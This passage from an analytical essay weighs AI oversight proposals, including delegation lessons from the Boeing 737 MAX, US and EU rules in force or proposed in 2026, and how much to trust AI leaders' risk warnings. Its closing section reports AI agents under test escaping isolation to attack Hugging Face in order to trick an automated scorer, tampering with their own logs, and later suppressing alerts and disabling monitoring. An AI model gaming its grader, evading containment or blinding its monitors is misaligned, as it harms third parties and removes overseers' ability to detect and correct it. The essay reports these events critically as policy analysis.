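Bank supervisors have also failed despite having the legal power to demand changes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unaddressed warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but didn't press the bank hard enough to fix them.

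### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei took the FAA as his model, so the agency's worst failure in recent decades is a good test of his proposal. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA had certified the plane, but Boeing employees did much of the work. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's staff to carry out tests and approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them, but Boeing paid their salaries.

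Late in development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design. Key FAA engineers assessing the plane's safety did not know about the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge for itself whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

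According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure from the company. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

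The FAA made its most serious mistake after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, and most other countries' regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Several of these problems could arise with AI. A developer can change a model, or the software around it, after an assessment. An assessor who depends on the company for information may never learn about the company's most worrying test. And an agency that relies on a company's experts for long enough may lose the ability to tell when they are wrong.

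The crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. No American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and delegation was normal throughout that time. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. But aviation had decades of accident investigations to learn from. AI regulators would be using the FAA's method without that experience, and they could not gain it by waiting for catastrophes to study.

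### The rules at the end of 2026

Few of the current rules combine independent checks with the authority to stop a model.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who checks the developer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials receive reports | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A new state office | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Independent auditors | Audit |
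| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | Withdrawal from the EU market |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary for developers | Federal agencies | Review, with no power to block |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Company staff and an outside auditor | Audit |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Audit, with emergency power to suspend |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators took part in assessing it. They must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require them to hire an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but nobody can use the law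 to stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on publication but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers help fund, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 went further by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as its main difference from the other two laws. Developers pay for those audits, so the Enron and Gujarat cases bear on how well the audits will work.

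California legislators have also drafted rules for those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That would have given them a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and people injured by a wrongly certified model could have been left without compensation. Amodei rejects this kind of protection in his November proposal.

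The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Public money pays for the Commission's checks, but most of the safety documents go to the Commission and not to the public. The Commission also does not approve models before release, so it has to notice a problem before it can act.

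The US executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. Under the executive order Donald Trump signed in June, federal agencies can review the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that participation is optional for developers. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing that version after industry objections. The public cannot tell how thorough a confidential review is, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

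The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires publication. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but breaking it carries no legal penalty. Its text does allow that it "may make sense to codify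 these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

### The federal bills

The most important bill before Congress in December 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow it, and report on new models before deploying them.

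The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. According to Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is harder to judge, and more useful to know, than whether the company has followed its own rules. Federal and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

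According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order. *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan's office, 2026), the bill itself, defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". An official might be able to show that a model already attacking computer networks posed such a risk. It would be much harder to show this for a model that seemed safe but that nobody understood well enough to be sure. Amodei's pacing principle covers the second model too, because an agency could block it for lacking adequate safeguards without proving that disaster was near.

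The bill grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the words of Trahan's office. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the June draft's federal audits would have expired after three years, along with the main restrictions on states. Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if the federal audits worked badly, states could not have replaced them with anything stronger until the override ended.

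Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of how companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A draft from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar have gone beyond oversight with a bill to ban superintelligence.

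Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many votes for a strong standalone law. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

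### Expertise and outdated rules

Governments know much less about frontier AI than the companies do. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, enough to pay 250 people the $400,000 that Karpf says Anthropic offers new recruits, with nothing left for computing power.

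One reply to this objection is to license private verifiers, which could pay higher salaries than a government and specialise in different dangers. But most would recruit from the same small pool as the developers, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer would hire its own verifier. The government would still need enough experts to recheck some of the verifiers' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It wouldn't need enough to build a frontier model, but its experts would have to be able to recognise an unsafe one without relying on the developer's judgment.

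Rules can also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that this may happen quickly to laws that define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses when running. They recommend regulating large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. This approach would also suit dangers like the Hugging Face attack, which came from how a company ran its tests.

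King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for leaving technical standards to the verifiers, who can update their methods without a new law. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, makes much the same argument. This makes the law more flexible, but if Congress requires only "acceptable" mitigation and the Commerce Department does not define that more precisely, a private body paid by the developer will decide how much danger the public should accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, sets a numerical limit on the risk it will tolerate.

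### Regulation that serves the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Critics of Anthropic think it is doing the same. The Hot Air column alleges that organisations with ties to the company would audit all its rivals. It also relays a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use, so the law could cover much smaller companies. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

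The worry about costs has some basis. If audits and reports cost every company $10 million a year, a company that earned $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on them, while one that earned $50 billion would spend only 0.02%. Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small companies and requiring more of the largest, as the FRONTIER Act does. They can also assign evaluators and bar those with ties to any developer, which would deal with most of the Hot Air allegation whether or not it is true.

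An industry can also capture its regulators by getting weak rules, or strong rules that nobody enforces. If the reports about the June executive order are right, the industry helped to cut a review period from 90 days to 30. The FAA's deference to Boeing put passengers in danger, even though it did not keep any rival out of the market. So if a legislator tried to avoid capture by rejecting every rule Anthropic supports, the result could be what much of the industry wants. It makes more sense to judge each proposal by who would pay for it and whom it would bind. A power to halt Anthropic's training could cost the company a great deal, although a company in the lead might also gain if the government slowed everyone down.

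### State power and foreign rivals

A government that can block AI models can abuse that power. It might punish a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, or approve a friendly company's model too easily. Amodei writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He would limit the blocking power to the four dangers he identifies, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

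Recent events give reason to worry that the government could abuse oversight powers. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump lobbied it directly. Oversight could also spread from safety to politics. Blackburn's draft would require audits of some AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Congress could guard against abuse by making the agency publish its reasons, setting deadlines for its decisions and letting companies appeal to a court. However, a company could use an appeal to delay action against a dangerous model. The risk of abuse is greatest with the power to block or halt, and much smaller with disclosure, because disclosure gives officials little power over a company beyond making it tell the truth.

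Foreign rivals might ignore American rules. Hot Air reports that Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on a published index. Observer reports that China has also objected to calls for a slowdown, which it sees as an attempt to stop it from catching up. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways, chiefly by restricting exports of advanced chips, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A large lead is hard to reconcile with the near tie in Hot Air's figures, though a single index may miss much of what separates the models.

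Foreign competition matters more when oversight is stricter. An American company loses little ground to a Chinese one by publishing a risk report or letting an auditor read its records. It could lose months if a regulator stopped a training run, and the public would be no safer if a less careful developer then took the lead. A government could therefore reasonably require disclosure and audits whatever China does, but want some agreement with China, or confidence in its own lead, before imposing long delays. In an emergency where a model is already out of control, however, stopping it protects people regardless of what any rival is building.

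## What leaders' acknowledgements of risk show

Most of the checks that supporters of oversight want are not yet in place, so governments and the public still depend on what AI companies' leaders tell them. Several of those leaders have said the technology they are building could kill everyone. Some listeners take this as a sign of honesty and become more inclined to believe the same leaders' claim that the benefits justify the risks. Others suspect the leaders of frightening people to sell a powerful product.

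### What leaders have said

Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the American nonprofit published on May 30, 2023. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, were among the first names on the list. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

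The organisers noted in their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that executives from Google had signed the statement but none from Meta had. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. The statement gave no probability of extinction and made no promises, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any plans.

A few leaders and senior researchers have since said how likely they think a disaster is. Their answers are hard to compare because they were not all talking about the same event. The table includes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, whose estimate appears in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave his.

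| Speaker | Date | Answer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | "Big enough to take seriously" | An AI catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | "Not all that high" | Things go wrong |

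Amodei now avoids giving a single figure for the chance of disaster. In the CNN interview quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said it was more useful to think of a fork in the road, where the chance is "very low" if people take the right path but could be higher than the often-cited 10% if they take the wrong one.

The overall risk of disaster is an average of the risks on the two paths, weighted by how likely people are to take each. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one. The overall risk is about 4% if people have a 90% chance of taking the right path, but more than 15% if they have a 50% chance. Amodei's answer leaves out how likely he thinks the right path is, and a government would need to know that before deciding how hard to intervene.

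Amodei gave his most specific warning in his September essay. He imagined a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that 6 to 12 months later it might be able to seize control of "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought it might do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

Several experts were unconvinced, according to reactions collected by The Guardian and reported in Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent AI sceptic, called the idea that the whole internet was vulnerable absurd. He doubted that anyone could disable Cloudflare, Google or Amazon's cloud service for long without a government's help. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor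 at the University of Surrey, said that the internet was too varied for one botnet to survive everywhere, and that traffic tends to route around damage.

Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relays an Axios report that many people inside AI companies expect a catastrophic event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack, and that top executives are privately planning for the public backlash. If the report is right, their public warnings are at least partly sincere.

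Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. Amodei's warning about the internet is easier to check because it has a date. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, so a year without one would not prove him wrong.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". As Outlook India points out, neither man endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying on September 15 that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

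### Admissions against interest

People who trust AI leaders' warnings reason much as American federal courts do about some hearsay, which is a statement someone made outside court that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts are wary of hearsay, but federal courts make an exception if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. By similar reasoning, customers should probably listen if a car maker tells them its brakes might fail, because it would not normally say so.

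AI leaders sometimes acknowledge risks when doing so could hurt their companies. Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* interview that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the risks. He said this about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that a warning from Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, might complicate the company's stock market listing.

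The warnings did no obvious harm to the listing. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on November 19, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), though they might have risen further if everyone at the company had kept quiet. But the relevant loss is the one a speaker could expect when speaking. Investors had heard such warnings for three years and kept buying, so a leader might reasonably have expected to lose little.

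An admission also does less harm to the speaker's own company when it applies to the whole industry. Amodei's remark about lying did more damage to companies that had denied the risks than to Anthropic, which is known for talking about them. He conceded more when he wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too.

By November, leaders were using AI risk to criticise one another. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called giving up human control in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei complained about chief executives who repeat that AI should be "just a tool" but build the same products as everyone else. The Standard's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports all three remarks. A warning about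 a rival's plans does the speaker no harm and may win customers, so it is not an admission against interest.

### The marketing argument

When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco executives defended themselves by asking for more research. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Kayser-Bril, who is head of journalism at the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this also lets them suggest that only the people who built such dangerous systems can control them.

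Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, then praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

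These events are consistent with a planned diversion, but also with executives who were sincerely worried and politicians who weakened the law for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plot. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The final Act also gave the makers of the most capable models extra duties because of the large-scale risks those models pose, which would be surprising if the warnings were a campaign to avoid regulation.

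The simpler version of the argument is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and investors like powerful products. In September, some readers saw Amodei's essay as a ploy ahead of the stock market listing. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed it that way. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest and points out that he called for safety regulation long before he had any power to influence it.

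### Believing it and building anyway

An executive can sincerely believe a warning about AI and still behave much like someone who doesn't. In June 2015, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

Amodei told CBS that the speed of progress was a warning sign, but that Anthropic would keep releasing more advanced models and test each one properly. He also said he was uncomfortable that a private company was building this technology, and had always found it "very strange". Someone who thinks the AI race will go on regardless, and that careful companies make it safer, can say all this without hypocrisy. But his listeners learn more about how he feels than about what Anthropic will do. A pause or a shelved release is better evidence of what a company believes, because it costs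 the company money.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post reported by NDTV that the warnings about AI were "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are, whereas marketing would normally exaggerate it.

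### Specialised companies and Big Tech

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the marketing argument by comparing what technology executives had said about extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned about it, but most heads of the largest technology companies had dismissed or avoided the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the fear "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who Lovely found had plainly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

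Lovely asked why so few of these people gave such warnings if they were good for business. He also found that leaders who had warned of disaster tended to become more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. And if the warnings were a bid for regulation, it is odd that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

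Nvidia has gained as much from the AI boom as any company, but its chief executive has played down fears about AI. This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole spreads fear to sell AI. The marketing argument is more plausible when applied only to some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to put billions into young companies and persuade researchers to leave good jobs, so dramatic claims may have been useful to them. Microsoft and Apple already had enormous businesses and had more to lose if regulators became alarmed.

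Another, innocent explanation for the pattern is that people who worried about AI were more likely to start AI companies. This makes early statements such as Altman's 2015 post especially useful, because he had no AI company to promote when he wrote it, though the post may have helped him recruit for one.

Since Lovely wrote, some leaders have become gloomier again. Amodei called for a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic's stock market listing, so people who think he is sincere and people who think he is marketing can both cite the timing as evidence.

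Knowing the executives' motives would not settle which of them are right. Either most of the Big Tech leaders played down a serious risk, or the heads of the specialised companies exaggerated a lesser one. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI similarly argue in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real, and that anyone who wants to know should study the technology rather than companies' press releases. They add that researchers with no corporate incentives, including themselves, were giving the same warnings years before these companies existed.

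Even if AI developers benefit from calling AI dangerous, it doesn't follow that AI is harmless. The best way to find out is to examine the technical arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, but that is hard for someone who cannot judge them. Such a person has to rely partly on what other people say, so it matters how likely those people would be to say it if it were false.

### How much an admission is worth

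Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is serious. She also thinks a leader would admit a serious risk 80% of the time. Out of 100 possible cases, the risk is serious in 20, and the leader admits it in 16 of those.

How much an admission should raise her estimate depends on how often leaders would make one in the other 80 cases, where the risk is not serious. If they would do so 20% of the time, perhaps because they were mistaken, there would be 16 incorrect admissions. Half of all admissions would then be correct, so hearing one should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. If leaders liked the publicity and would do so 60% of the time, there would be 48 incorrect admissions. Only a quarter of all admissions would then be correct, so her estimate should rise to 25%.

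If Kayser-Bril is right about the executives' motives, their warnings deserve much less attention, but readers still have no reason to be less worried than they were before hearing them.

More admissions would be stronger evidence if they were independent. With the 20% rate of false admissions, admissions from three leaders who had each reached the same conclusion from separate evidence should raise her estimate to 94%. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same sentence and had read much of the same research, and Amodei used to work at OpenAI, so she should treat their signatures as much weaker evidence than three independent warnings.

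Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and a leader tells her that they do. Suppose also that leaders would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, because someone who did not believe it would probably not be running an AI company. Her estimate should then rise only to 53%. She would learn much more from a leader's refusal to say it, which should lower her estimate to 25%.

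These figures are invented, and a listener who thinks leaders are more scrupulous can choose others. But an AI company can survive with a chief executive who never mentions extinction, as many large technology companies have, while it is hard to imagine one surviving for long if its chief executive says the product does more harm than good. A listener can therefore learn something when a leader admits danger, but she learns very little when a leader says the product does more good than harm.

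Leaders often acknowledge risks and offer reassurance together. In the CBS interview in which he accused the industry of lying, Amodei also said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks and that building it properly would reduce those risks, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. His frankness about the industry can make readers too quick to believe his reassurance.

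The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in Williamson v. United States (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's rental car. He admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to someone else. The court ruled that the exception for damaging statements covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. Because mixing in some truth is a good way to lie, admitting a crime does not make the rest of the story more credible.

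The same rule applies even if Amodei is not lying. His frankness about the dangers is a reason to think he is sincere, but a sincere person can still overestimate his company's ability to control them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Channel 4 News in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He thought it was good that Anthropic warned people, but he was not convinced by its argument for carrying on in case China gets there first.

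### Warnings from people with less to gain

Employees know much of what their leaders know, and few of them stand to make billions. In July 2026, employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about two months before Amodei used the same phrase for his own proposal and linked to the letter. People who sign such a letter while still working in the industry risk annoying their managers and may reduce the value of their shares. They also have no new product to announce. Their warning is therefore harder to explain as marketing, though they too may earn more if AI succeeds.

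People who resign give up more than leaders who acknowledge risk and stay. Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he left, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and stressed that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company. Both can be true, since the most responsible company in an industry may still not be responsible enough. But anyone who heard only Amodei's account would have missed Coxon's accusation against Anthropic.

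It is less clear how much money Coxon gave up. Winnerman (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that Coxon had walked away from his stock options. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which suggests that he still had some. In either case, he could not spend the money himself, so he has little financial reason to make Anthropic sound more powerful than it is.

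Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. His refusal is still strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

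A person can sacrifice a lot for a belief and still be wrong. People who resign in protest are also likely to be among the most worried at a company, just as founders are likely to be among the most optimistic. Suppose 1,000 employees make honest but imprecise estimates of the risk, and the ten most alarmed resign and explain why. The public would hear ten sincere warnings, all based on estimates above the company average. A letter signed by a large share of the staff gives a fairer picture, and an anonymous survey of all staff would be fairer still.

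A 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts avoids part of this problem, because most respondents had no AI company to promote and had not resigned from one in protest. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects over a century. But even the median, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 0.05% a year, five times the highest annual risk of death that Britain's Health and Safety Executive would normally let anyone impose on a member of the public.

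## How developers' safety and benefit claims have held up

Goldman thought that track records might be the evidence that helps laypeople most. The leading AI companies have only short track records, but these grew quickly in 2026, when outsiders could compare several of the companies' claims with what happened afterwards.

### OpenAI's assurances about testing

Testing how well a model can hack requires letting it try. OpenAI runs such tests with the model's usual refusals turned down, so the public is safe only if the company contains the model and monitors what it does. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it did both, promising strict control, constant oversight and test environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

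In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took full control of at least one of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on July 21, it still described its test environment as "highly isolated". That phrase described only what its engineers had intended. They had designed the environment without direct internet access, but the agents had already got out.

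OpenAI had received warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents passing messages through a channel that nobody had set up for them, and saw others reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same channel. The staff on call let the test continue, and the attack peaked two weeks later. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

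The alarm worked, at least in June, and the failure came when someone had to decide whether to interrupt the work. A developer estimating how well its safeguards will perform therefore has to allow for the chance that its staff will see a warning and carry on. Outsiders can hardly judge that chance from a description of the monitoring software.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert at OpenAI followed on July 19, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI said in an August talk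 that it learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California's lawyers, however, write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face, the victim, had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker.

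OpenAI's first explanation of the attack also needed correcting. In July it said that all the evidence suggested the agents were fixated on finding solutions to the hacking test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's invitation and reached a different conclusion in August. Forlini reports that they found the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers. The agents tampered with the logs of their own actions for the same reason. Cheating that involves learning to deceive the scorer is harder to catch the next time than simply stealing answers, and the public learned that the agents had done this from outsiders with access to the transcripts.

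OpenAI said in August that it had strengthened its monitoring and was making sure that models under test stayed isolated. But on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The incident was much less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed it within days. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

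OpenAI's warnings have held up better than its reassurances. The company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as California's lawyers point out, and it was right, though the attack came from OpenAI itself. California argues that the warnings show the attack was foreseeable.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. According to Reuters, this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. He accuses the company of breaking California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means an activity that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

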